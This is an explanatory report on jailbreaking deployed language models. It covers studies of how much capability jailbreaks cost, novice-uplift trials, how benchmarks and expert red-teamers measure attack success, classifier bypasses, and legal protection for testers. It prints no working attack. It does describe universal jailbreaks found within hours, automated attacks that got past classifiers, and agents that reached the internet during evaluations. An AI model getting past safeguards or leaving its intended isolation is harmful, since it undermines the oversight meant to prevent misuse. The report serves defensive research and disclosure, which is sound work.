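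A low score could mean that the model was still partly refusing or that the jailbreak had made it less capable. To tell these apart, Souly and colleagues tested the same jailbreaks in two settings that should not trigger refusals. They put the forbidden requests to a model without safety training, and they gave harmless exam questions to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. In both settings, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to make the answers worse.

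Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more exactly. It is hard to grade instructions for a weapon, so they made models treat harmless questions as forbidden. For example, they instructed or trained a model to refuse all mathematics, used a jailbreak to get past the refusal, and checked whether the answer was right. They called the loss the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy without safeguards

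"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight kinds of jailbreak, mostly on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, and measured how much accuracy the models lost, which it calls the jailbreak tax. It counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals did not raise the tax. The worst jailbreak reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics by 92%, so a model that normally solves 94 problems out of 100 would solve only seven or eight. Other jailbreaks reduced accuracy by almost nothing. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax, and larger models did not lose less accuracy.

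In one example, a word problem about a smuggler's deliveries, the jailbroken model explained its reasoning in detail but made a mistake partway through and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. That arithmetic is easy to check, but a novice given a laboratory procedure with a similar mistake may not notice it until the experiment fails, and may not know why it failed.

Newer models lose much less capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. On average, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while the strongest, Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. The weaker models often could not understand the jailbroken requests, while the stronger ones usually could. On all five sets of questions, Opus 4.6 with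 a jailbreak scored higher on average than the older Sonnet 4.5 without one.

The most worrying result came from the strongest attack Zhu and colleagues tried, which was automated. It got past Anthropic's classifiers with 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful requests, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Anthropic built the classifiers and wrote the paper, so it had no obvious reason to overstate the attack's success. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses to a jailbreak, in arguing that a model is safe to release.

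However, the tax has not disappeared. It was nearly twice as large on the questions that required the most reasoning as on those that mainly required recall. In a preliminary experiment where the model had to carry out a task over many steps, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also couldn't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so their low tax wouldn't help an attacker much. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and reported the best result. An attacker without an answer key couldn't know which way had worked best, and would probably lose more accuracy than these figures suggest.

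Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models. If the trend has continued, a jailbreak that works on a current model probably does little to degrade its answers to factual questions. Nobody has good figures for the effect on long projects, which pose most of the danger.

### Trials with novices

A controlled trial can measure what AI adds by giving it to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making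 a virus from its genetic sequence.

The models made no clear difference to whether participants completed the three central tasks, which was the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but the difference could have been due to chance. It also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. After combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

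This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result does make a very large effect unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

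Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with tasks done at a computer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. Another 47, who had studied technical subjects and could program, did longer tasks in just one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Four of the tests had results from experts who used only the internet, and novices with AI beat them on three.

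Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold, which is still a large effect. The UK AI Security Institute similarly found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. These results are compatible with the laboratory trial if models help people much more with working out what to do than with doing it by hand.

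The two trials differ in what they can show about safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers switched off, so their participants faced at least one fewer safeguard than ordinary users do. Their trial gives a rough idea of what novices would gain from a jailbreak that got past the classifiers without making the answers worse, but it can't show whether the classifiers would have stopped the participants.

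Zhang and colleagues did look at whether safeguards got in the way. They report in their summary that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information, but that figure is the share who gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards when writing about their work. Someone who met a refusal, reworded the question and carried on might never have mentioned it. Many of the questions also came from standard biology tests, which a developer may be happy for its model to answer, in which case the participants weren't bypassing anything. The result is a good reason to doubt that safeguards in mid-2025 slowed this kind of work very much, but it doesn't show that novices could easily jailbreak a model that would otherwise refuse.

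The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a randomized cybersecurity trial with 157 participants, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* explains that the trial was meant to show how access to AI affects attackers below expert level. These attackers are the right group to study because they have more to gain than a professional team like GTG-1002. But the trial tested access to AI in general, not access to a jailbreak.

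### Isolating the effect of a jailbreak

In the cases, real attackers got past safeguards, but no one knows what they would have achieved without doing so. None of the trials, which do have comparison groups, gave participants a jailbreak. Together, the cases and trials make it plausible that jailbreaks help some attackers work faster and make fewer mistakes, but they don't show how large the effect is or whether an open-weight model would provide the same help.

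The experiment suggested earlier, comparing a jailbroken model with an open-weight one, could measure the effect more fully with more groups. The table shows one possible design, with invented results. Participants in every group also have internet access.

| What the group can use | Share who complete the task |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8% |
| Commercial product with its safeguards on | 12% |
| The best open-weight model, with refusals removed | 20% |
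| Commercial product and a working jailbreak | 24% |
| The same commercial model without safeguards | 30% |

In this example the jailbreak doubles the success rate of people using the product, from 12% to 24%. It adds only four percentage points for someone who could have used the open-weight model instead. The jailbreak tax is 20%, since the rate would have been 30% with the safeguards off.

The researchers could keep the trial safe by borrowing the method from *The Jailbreak Tax*. The developer would make a version of its product that treats a harmless but difficult project as forbidden, so participants would have to jailbreak it to get help. It would be difficult to make these artificial safeguards as strong as the real ones. Another group could receive the product and have to find their own jailbreak, while the researchers recorded every refusal and how long it delayed the participants.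 This would answer the question that Zhang and colleagues could study only through what participants chose to write down.

The number of participants would be a bigger obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 12% and 24%, by the usual statistical standard, the trial would need about 160 people per group. Detecting the difference between 20% and 24% would take about 1,700 per group, more than 20 times as many as in the laboratory trial. Researchers could use fewer people if they scored how far each person got instead of only whether they finished. Otherwise, a trial of realistic size could show that a jailbreak defeats a product's safeguards in a way that matters, but would probably miss a modest advantage over the open-weight models that anyone can download.

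## How attacks on deployed models are tested and measured

The only way to find a working jailbreak is to attack a model and score its answers. Testers do this in two main ways. In a benchmark, a program sends the same fixed set of attacks to many models and scores the answers automatically. Expert red-teamers spend hours or weeks attacking one system. Benchmarks are better for comparing models, and expert red-teaming is better for estimating what a determined attacker could do.

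### The attacker's access

Testers must first decide what kind of attacker to imitate. In the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, published in October 2026, Maple and colleagues allowed the attacker one text message per attempt, with no follow-up and no view of the model's parameters or the developer's hidden instructions. This attacker roughly resembles someone who copies a prompt from a forum and tries it once, so the benchmark does not cover people who keep talking to the model after a refusal.

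Some testers get far more access than a criminal would. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let AISI's experts read the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdict on each attempt. With this information, testers can look for weak points systematically instead of guessing why an attempt failed. But their speed is a poor guide to how long an outsider would need, since a jailbreak that takes them three hours might take an outsider weeks. Someone who got hold of the finished jailbreak could probably use it without special access, so the developer still has to fix the weakness it exploits.

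### Requests and attempts

The choice of harmful requests strongly affects the score. MLCommons tested about 12,000 requests on 12 models. It kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely, then favored the ones that most models had handled safely. Two reviewers picked 24 requests in each of 11 subjects, 264 in all. This selection makes sense for a jailbreak test, because a request that every model already answers can't show whether an attack works. But it also means the scores don't estimate how often ordinary users get unsafe answers.

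In the tests described in its January 2026 *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, Anthropic gave red-teamers eight questions, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and asked for one technique that would get detailed answers to all of them. Eight questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but they are a reasonable test of whether a jailbreak is universal within that field.

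Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow. Suppose each try succeeds 2% of the time and the tries are independent. Each try fails 98% of the time, so the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

A developer could truthfully advertise that its model resists 98% of attacks, and a patient attacker would still usually get through.

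The calculation depends on the tries being independent. If the 2% comes from a few requests that always work, repeating any of the others will never succeed. But a person who learns from each failure may do better than 87%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead measures repeated attempts directly. In its tests of long conversations, an automated attacker adjusts its strategy as it goes, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts.

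The same arithmetic limits what testers can conclude when they find nothing. If an attack worked 1% of the time, 300 independent tries would all fail about 5% of the time. So 300 failures in a row are good evidence that the success rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. At a 1% success rate, an attacker with 100 tries would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Judging the answers

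A model may give some unsafe answers without any jailbreak, so testers need a baseline. They send each request in plain form, send it again inside a jailbreak, and compare the results. MLCommons calls the difference the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers without the attack − share of safe answers under attack

Another AI model usually judges which answers are unsafe. Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort the score when unsafe answers are rare.

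Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests. The judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 200 are harmful, and the judge catches 180 of them. It also flags 294 of the 9,800 safe answers. The measured rate is:

(0.02 × 0.90) + (0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 4.7%

That is more than twice the true rate, and most of the answers the judge flagged were safe. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation:

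true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (4.74 − 3) / (90 − 3), which is 2% again. But testers rarely know the error rates for the particular answers they are scoring.

Subtracting a baseline removes some of the error. If an attack raises the true rate from 2% to 12%, this judge would report a rise from 4.7% to 13.4%. Both figures are too high, but the increase of 8.7 percentage points is close to the true increase of 10. The subtraction works only if the judge is equally accurate with and without the attack, and jailbroken answers are often harder to judge because they may be in code or part of a story.

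Testers therefore ask people to check a sample. For MLCommons, nine reviewers independently judged the same 40 answers and mostly agreed on which were unsafe (reliability score 0.88). A single reviewer then labeled the other 819 in the sample, so it is unknown how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

An answer graded unsafe may still be useless to an attacker. MLCommons gives each answer one score for whether it treats the harmful behavior as acceptable and another for whether it gives practical help. In most subjects, the top score on either is enough for the answer to count as unsafe. An answer that praises a crime without explaining how to commit it therefore counts as unsafe. This is sensible for a general safety test, but it makes the total number of unsafe answers a poor measure of what criminals could gain.

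Anthropic's method is closer to measuring usefulness. A model without safeguards first answers each question, and language models turn its answers into a checklist of important details. A jailbroken answer passes if it scores at least half as high as that model's answer. This filters out vague answers, but if the model without safeguards makes a mistake, a jailbroken answer may earn credit for repeating it. Specialists can reduce this risk by writing the checklist themselves, as they did for some of the biological tests that OpenAI commissioned for GPT-5.5.

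Testers can also check whether a jailbroken model can still complete tasks. OpenAI tested its best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks and the ordinary model solved 83.6%. The jailbreak barely reduced the quality of the model's answers, though cruder techniques can reduce it substantially.

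### The MLCommons results

MLCommons tested eight open-weight models with eleven attacks. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. The table shows some of the subjects.

| Subject | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
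| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven subjects | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

Without jailbreaks, the models gave the fewest unsafe answers to requests about violent crime and weapons, but jailbreaks increased unsafe answers most on these subjects. A test without jailbreaks would have made them look much safer than the others. However, the baseline rates are based on very few answers. Eight models answering 24 requests each give 192 answers, so a rate of 1.56% means three were unsafe.

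Success rates also varied by type of attack. Attacks that used role-play or ready-made templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for several other types. Real attackers don't choose their methods at random, and if they know which type works best, 35.7% is a better guide to the danger than the 18.65% average, although it too covers only attacks limited to a single message.

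Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. There are several possible reasons:

- The model may recognize the jailbreak and refuse because of it. It might answer a mildly unsafe question that someone asks plainly, but refuse the same question inside a familiar jailbreak template.
- The model may not understand the disguised request, and so give a harmless answer by accident.
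- The judge may not understand the disguised answer, and so miss the harm in it.

Only the first of these is real resistance, and it may not protect the model from an unfamiliar attack. MLCommons could not tell which explanation was right. It could learn more by putting harmless requests inside the same templates, because a model that refused those too would be reacting to the template.

The overall result does not by itself show progress, because MLCommons changed the models, the requests, the attacks and the judge after v0.5, the earlier version of the benchmark. That version reported a gap of 19.8 points, and the new gap is less than half as large, but the choice of models alone could account for much of the difference. The three smaller models in the new test had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old result, and the larger models brought the average down. To measure progress,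 MLCommons would have to run old and new models through the same version of the test.

The judge's errors are another reason for caution. In the sample that people checked, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. It cannot have flagged safe answers at that rate across the whole benchmark, because even a perfectly safe model would then have scored 37.9%, about twice the reported average of 18.65%. The checked sample must have been unusually hard to judge, so its error rates can't be used to correct that average. MLCommons advises against treating its percentages as precise and grades each model relative to a fixed reference model. This cancels errors that affect all models equally, but not errors that depend on how a particular model writes.

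It also omits each model's results by subject, because it could not yet give them reliable margins of error. This makes the benchmark less useful for choosing between models, but a ranking based on 24 requests per subject could easily have been wrong.

### Model size and location

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, examined model size and where a request appears to come from, both of which can distort comparisons between models. Pal put 400 plain requests to each of twelve models, then repeated the requests inside published jailbreaks. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the attack success rate fell from 70.8% for the smallest model to 12.6% for the largest.

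Some of that difference may have other causes. Pal ran compressed versions of the small models on a single free graphics chip, while companies hosted the large ones and may have added filters. The models also used different settings for choosing each word. All of them were old when the study appeared in November 2026, so its lessons about measurement are more useful than its rankings.

The judge was least reliable on the least resistant model, where its reliability mattered most. One person rechecked a tenth of the answers, and Pal compared that person's ratings with the judge's on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement was 0.91 for two of the most resistant models but 0.71 for the least resistant one. Weak models often gave confused answers that were neither a clear refusal nor clear help. For the smallest Qwen model, 70.8% of answers counted as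 successful jailbreaks and 31.1% as confused, which adds up to more than 100%, so some answers must have counted as both.

False alarms distort the results more when harmful answers are rare. The largest Qwen model gave apparently harmful answers to 1.8% of plain requests. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers and caught 90% of harmful ones, the true rate would be about 0.9%. If it wrongly flagged 1.8% of safe answers, the true rate could be zero. Jailbreaks had seemed to multiply the odds of a harmful answer slightly more for small models than for large ones, but the difference almost disappeared when Pal corrected for a 1% false-alarm rate. The large gap in success rates between small and large models remained in a separate check that removed every confused answer.

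To test the effect of location, Pal sent the same requests through internet connections in Tokyo, Mumbai, San Francisco, Moscow and Berlin. The city made no detectable difference, but the test would probably have missed a change of less than five to eight points in any one city. Pal also reached three of the four models through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes each request to a company hosting the model, so that company may never learn which city the user is in. Pal sent requests directly only to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and got usable results for it from just three cities. The study is therefore stronger evidence about requests sent through a gateway than about requests sent directly.

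Gateways are a problem for other tests too. By default, OpenRouter chooses the hosting company by price, availability and speed, so the company can change between runs. A tester may think two results describe the same system when the requests went to companies with different filters.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

Expert red-teamers usually report how long it took to find a universal jailbreak. This time is easier to interpret than an average over fixed prompts because it roughly indicates how much effort an attacker would need. It also shows that protection is uneven. According to Davies, AISI needed about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse, but ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

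The UK AI Security Institute reports that it has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. For GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had provided, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the experts couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI gave them had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity hacking jailbreaks from other outside testers, but this doesn't establish whether it would have stopped the institute's experts.

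The institute and OpenAI repeated several rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6 Sol. The experts found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full hacking ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported attack before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI's automated testing had looked more reassuring. The company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the model solved 10% of the CyberGym tasks with safeguards on, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. That last result covers only one attack, and people with detailed access kept finding others. FAR.AI's automated search had also failed against this model, so a failed automated search can't replace testing by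 skilled people.

CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, reports that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. This could be consistent with a claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, because an attack can keep working throughout a long task and still unlock only a narrow range of requests. CNAS calls the GPT-5.5 jailbreak universal but does not use the word for the Fable 5 jailbreak. Anthropic used the phrase "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for a different attack, which researchers at Amazon and other companies had reported.

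These times are not precise enough to rank developers, because the institute's experts had different amounts of access in different tests. The experts also had years of practice, and the six hours on GPT-5.5 do not include the time they spent learning from earlier models. A newcomer would need longer, unless the experts' methods became public.

OpenAI published tests of GPT-6 Astra running without its production safeguards, such as classifiers. The fixed prompts in those tests came from automated attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. The same bias may affect OpenAI's figures for hacking-related jailbreaks, in which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognize a particular attacker's style.

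### Anthropic's classifier tests

Anthropic's January 2026 tests are among the largest that any developer has described in detail. The company paid outside red-teamers up to $35,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the eight questions it got the model to answer. Anthropic called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer at least six of them with half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table gives the results from *Constitutional Classifiers* for four versions of the safeguards.

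| Safeguards | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheaper classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, which also checks the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

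Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final version. They found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. This is strong evidence that the safeguards stop casual attackers and many skilled ones.

The result is weaker evidence that the final version is better than the earlier ones, because red-teamers made fewer attempts on it. At the previous version's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the oldest version's rate, there would be one or none about 12% of the time. These estimates assume the attempts were independent, but each person made many related ones. Anthropic also replaced half of the questions and changed the payments between tests, and the classifiers guarded different Claude models.

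The result for "universal" jailbreaks also depends on the definition. In a footnote, Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in a field. The high-risk vulnerability in the final version worked on at least six of the eight questions, so it would arguably qualify. Anthropic's statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak uses a stricter standard, which requires answers to all eight. CNAS repeated the result as "zero universal jailbreaks" without mentioning the difference.

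Results depend heavily on who attacks the model. According to another footnote, the third version in the table also went through the paid program without a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, but experts outside the program then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final version's success in the same program therefore does not establish that it would hold out against those experts.

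### Keeping the tests safe

Testers try to learn whether an attack works without causing the harm themselves. Anthropic's red-teamers had to obtain written answers, which could be scored without making a weapon. OpenAI used CyberGym to measure hacking ability on test problems instead of a real company's network. Testers can use harmless questions when they only need to know whether a jailbreak makes a model less accurate.

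The prompts and answers are still dangerous if left unsecured. MLCommons keeps the full records in secure storage and shows them only to approved auditors and researchers. It publishes the scoring rules and average results but not the prompts, the code or the names of the attacks. Maple and colleagues treat every release as irreversible and judge it by the worst harm it could realistically cause. Keeping the prompts secret also protects the test, because developers who knew them could train their models to refuse those prompts and little else.

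This concern was one reason MLCommons tested only open-weight models. With these models, it could control who kept copies of the prompts, whereas a company hosting a closed model might have stored them. Some companies' terms of service might also have prohibited the tests, which is a common obstacle for outside testers.

Anthropic had to guard against people who might join its program to misuse the model. It counted attempts only from users whose requests the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time, because it thought others might not be red-teaming. This made the number of attempts more meaningful but did not stop people from using the program for free access. Partly to prevent misuse, Anthropic later stopped giving out general credits and instead gave participants access under a separate model name that used no credits.

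Tests of agents also need physical or technical barriers, because an agent can act on its own. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during outside cybersecurity evaluations. One evaluator, AISI, had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the hacking classifiers to measure the model's full ability. Another, Irregular, had intended to keep its tests isolated. These evaluations tested ability, not jailbreaks, but a jailbroken agent could also reach the internet. Testers should block an agent's access to real targets before they try to jailbreak it.

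### What only the deployed system can reveal

Developers can test each safeguard separately, but they can't reliably calculate from those results how well the safeguards work together. In one of OpenAI's tests, 41% of hacking jailbreaks got past GPT-5.6 Sol, and in another, its monitoring system missed 19.4% of risky hacking activity. Multiplying these rates gives about 8%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how many attacks would get past both, because the tests used different requests and attacks that get past the model may also be more likely to get past the monitor. AISI tested the safeguards together and found jailbreaks that worked reliably.

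Testing the whole system can also reveal ordinary engineering mistakes that testing the model alone would miss. Anthropic found during red-teaming that bugs in the software around a classifier could work as jailbreaks. A classifier that performs very well in the laboratory might still fail if the product doesn't send it the whole conversation.

Some protections, such as account bans, take effect only over time. Someone who needed thousands of failed attempts to find a jailbreak might lose several accounts. A test that lets people keep trying indefinitely leaves out this protection, so it may make the product look easier to attack than it is. A test of single messages may make the product look harder to attack than it is, because it doesn't show whether someone can build up to a harmful request over a long conversation.

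Testing works best when testers attack the system while the developer can still change it. OpenAI and AISI tested biological safeguards this way before the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025. AISI examined everything from individual answers to the finished product, OpenAI made fixes, and AISI tested again. The two teams met about once a week.

### Why results expire

Test results can go out of date when a company changes its system, and a new model is not necessarily safer in every respect. In OpenAI's tests of severe biological requests, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unsafe answers 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It also refused far fewer harmless biology questions. OpenAI may have considered that a good trade-off, but anyone relying on the older result would have slightly overestimated how often the new model avoids unsafe answers.

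Changes to a deployed model or its availability can make a test impossible to repeat. MLCommons had planned to test ten models but lost two when the company hosting them changed what it offered. Google had retired one generation of Gemini before Pal began. A useful report gives the exact version, the date, the settings and which safeguards were on, so readers know what the result applies to.

A test result can become outdated even if the system stays the same, because attackers improve. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its classifiers had survived 1,736 hours of attacks. The next month, AISI developed what CNAS describes as the strongest jailbreaking method yet for models whose internals are secret, so the same classifiers might not have survived as long if tested in March.

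Developers can keep old jailbreaks and try them on every new version, as OpenAI did with Astra. This catches fixes that have stopped working and takes few resources once automated. It can't catch attacks nobody has thought of yet, so developers also need to bring in people with new ideas, and do so again after any major change to the model or its safeguards.

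## Legal protection for testers and ways to report a jailbreak

Outsiders who test a commercial model for jailbreaks usually break its terms of use, because they have to ask the model for help that the developer forbids. The developer can then close the tester's account or, in principle, sue, even if the tester planned to report the flaw.

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues said they knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found plagiarized work in the output of its image generator. It gave no refunds, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most other cases to protect the researchers. Their evidence came from informal conversations with colleagues, so it can't show how often suspensions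 happened. They also noted that OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules.

Even if suspensions are rare, the threat of one can affect research, because a researcher who loses an account loses it for every other project too. Some researchers waited to see what happened to whoever went first, and some chose milder subjects. Many preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack on their own computers without risking their accounts, but this didn't test the safeguards on commercial products.

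### Two kinds of safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues divided the safe harbor into a legal promise not to sue good-faith testers and a technical promise not to suspend or restrict their accounts, because lawsuits and suspensions are different threats.

The legal promise mainly concerns two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorized access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress passed both laws long before today's AI chatbots existed, and lawyers can argue about whether either applies to a jailbreak. A company can remove most of that uncertainty by stating in advance that it considers testing under its rules authorized.

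In return, testers would attack only the systems the company had listed, avoid harming users or looking at their data, and promptly report what they found. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who broke these rules would lose the protection, so it would not help criminals in court.

In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves the decision about whether a tester had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important thing to change, since testers who embarrass a company can't safely rely on that company to judge their motives.

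A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors. In some places, making a model generate certain material, especially sexual images of children, is a crime whatever the purpose. In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged", but a later administration could withdraw it. The policy defines such research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a prosecutor might not accept that a chatbot has one because it can be made to give forbidden advice.

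The technical promise is harder to keep because a company has to tell testers from attackers while both are typing the same requests. Longpre and colleagues suggested two methods. A university or nonprofit could approve researchers in advance, give them traceable access, and answer for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts as usual but offer an independent appeal and reinstate researchers who had followed the rules.

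Attackers can also claim to be testers, as the spies who used Claude in 2025 did when they said they were testing their clients' defenses. An appeal after the fact would not have stopped them from getting help in the meantime. Appeals work for researchers only because the company's ordinary safeguards stay on, so an attacker gains nothing by falsely claiming to be a researcher. Approval in advance allows more freedom, but it favors people with an institution behind them. Longpre and colleagues criticized the companies' own research programs for favoring the well connected, and a university that approved researchers could do the same.

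### The copyright exemption

Campaigners also tried to remove the legal threat posed by section 1201. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain activities from the section, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Security researchers already had an exemption, and in the round that ended in 2024, campaigners asked for another covering research into the "trustworthiness" of generative AI. They wanted to study harmful output, including biased, sexually explicit and copyright-infringing material. Longpre was on the panel at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024), along with representatives of the groups that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs.

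Opponents called the request premature and so broad that it might cover Blu-ray players, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that the Register of Copyrights must consult, supported an exemption. It thought section 1201 didn't apply to most of the research but that some prompts might violate it, and it believed the academics who said the law discouraged their work.

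The Register recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. The Register found that an exemption wouldn't solve the researchers' problems, which came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. A company can close an account without relying on copyright law. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the denial was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Librarian urged Congress to consider the issue.

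The Register's reasoning supports the proposal for two separate promises. Even a complete exemption would have protected researchers from only one kind of lawsuit, and they would still have needed a technical safe harbor to keep their accounts. The decision also left open whether a jailbreak could ever violate section 1201. Exemptions last three years, so researchers can ask again in the round due in 2027.

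### What protects a tester in 2026

OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. By July 2024 it was promising to protect research on "model issues" that followed its policy, although it wanted those reports on a separate form.

Anthropic's protection for jailbreak research is less clear. In the May 2026 version of its bug bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow the policy "in our sole determination". The company is therefore still the only judge of good faith, two years after Longpre and colleagues objected. Jailbreaks are outside the program, and Anthropic asks people to email them instead, so a tester who does this can't be sure that the promise applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, has the same gap. It excludes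 "adversarial testing of our models", but Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a different email address.

Anthropic authorizes people accepted into its private jailbreak bounty to attack a special copy of its product, so they are better protected than other testers. This is close to a technical safe harbor, but it covers only people the company has chosen.

Governments have paid more attention to what companies must report than to who may test their models. The EU AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. That may make some failures public, but it doesn't stop a company from suspending a tester who finds one.

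### The case for shared reporting

A tester with full legal protection still needs somewhere to report a flaw. Longpre and 33 co-authors argued in "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" (2025) that many outsiders who find a flaw tell nobody or tell only one company, even though other companies' models often have the same weakness. Longpre and Appel summarize the paper's three main proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

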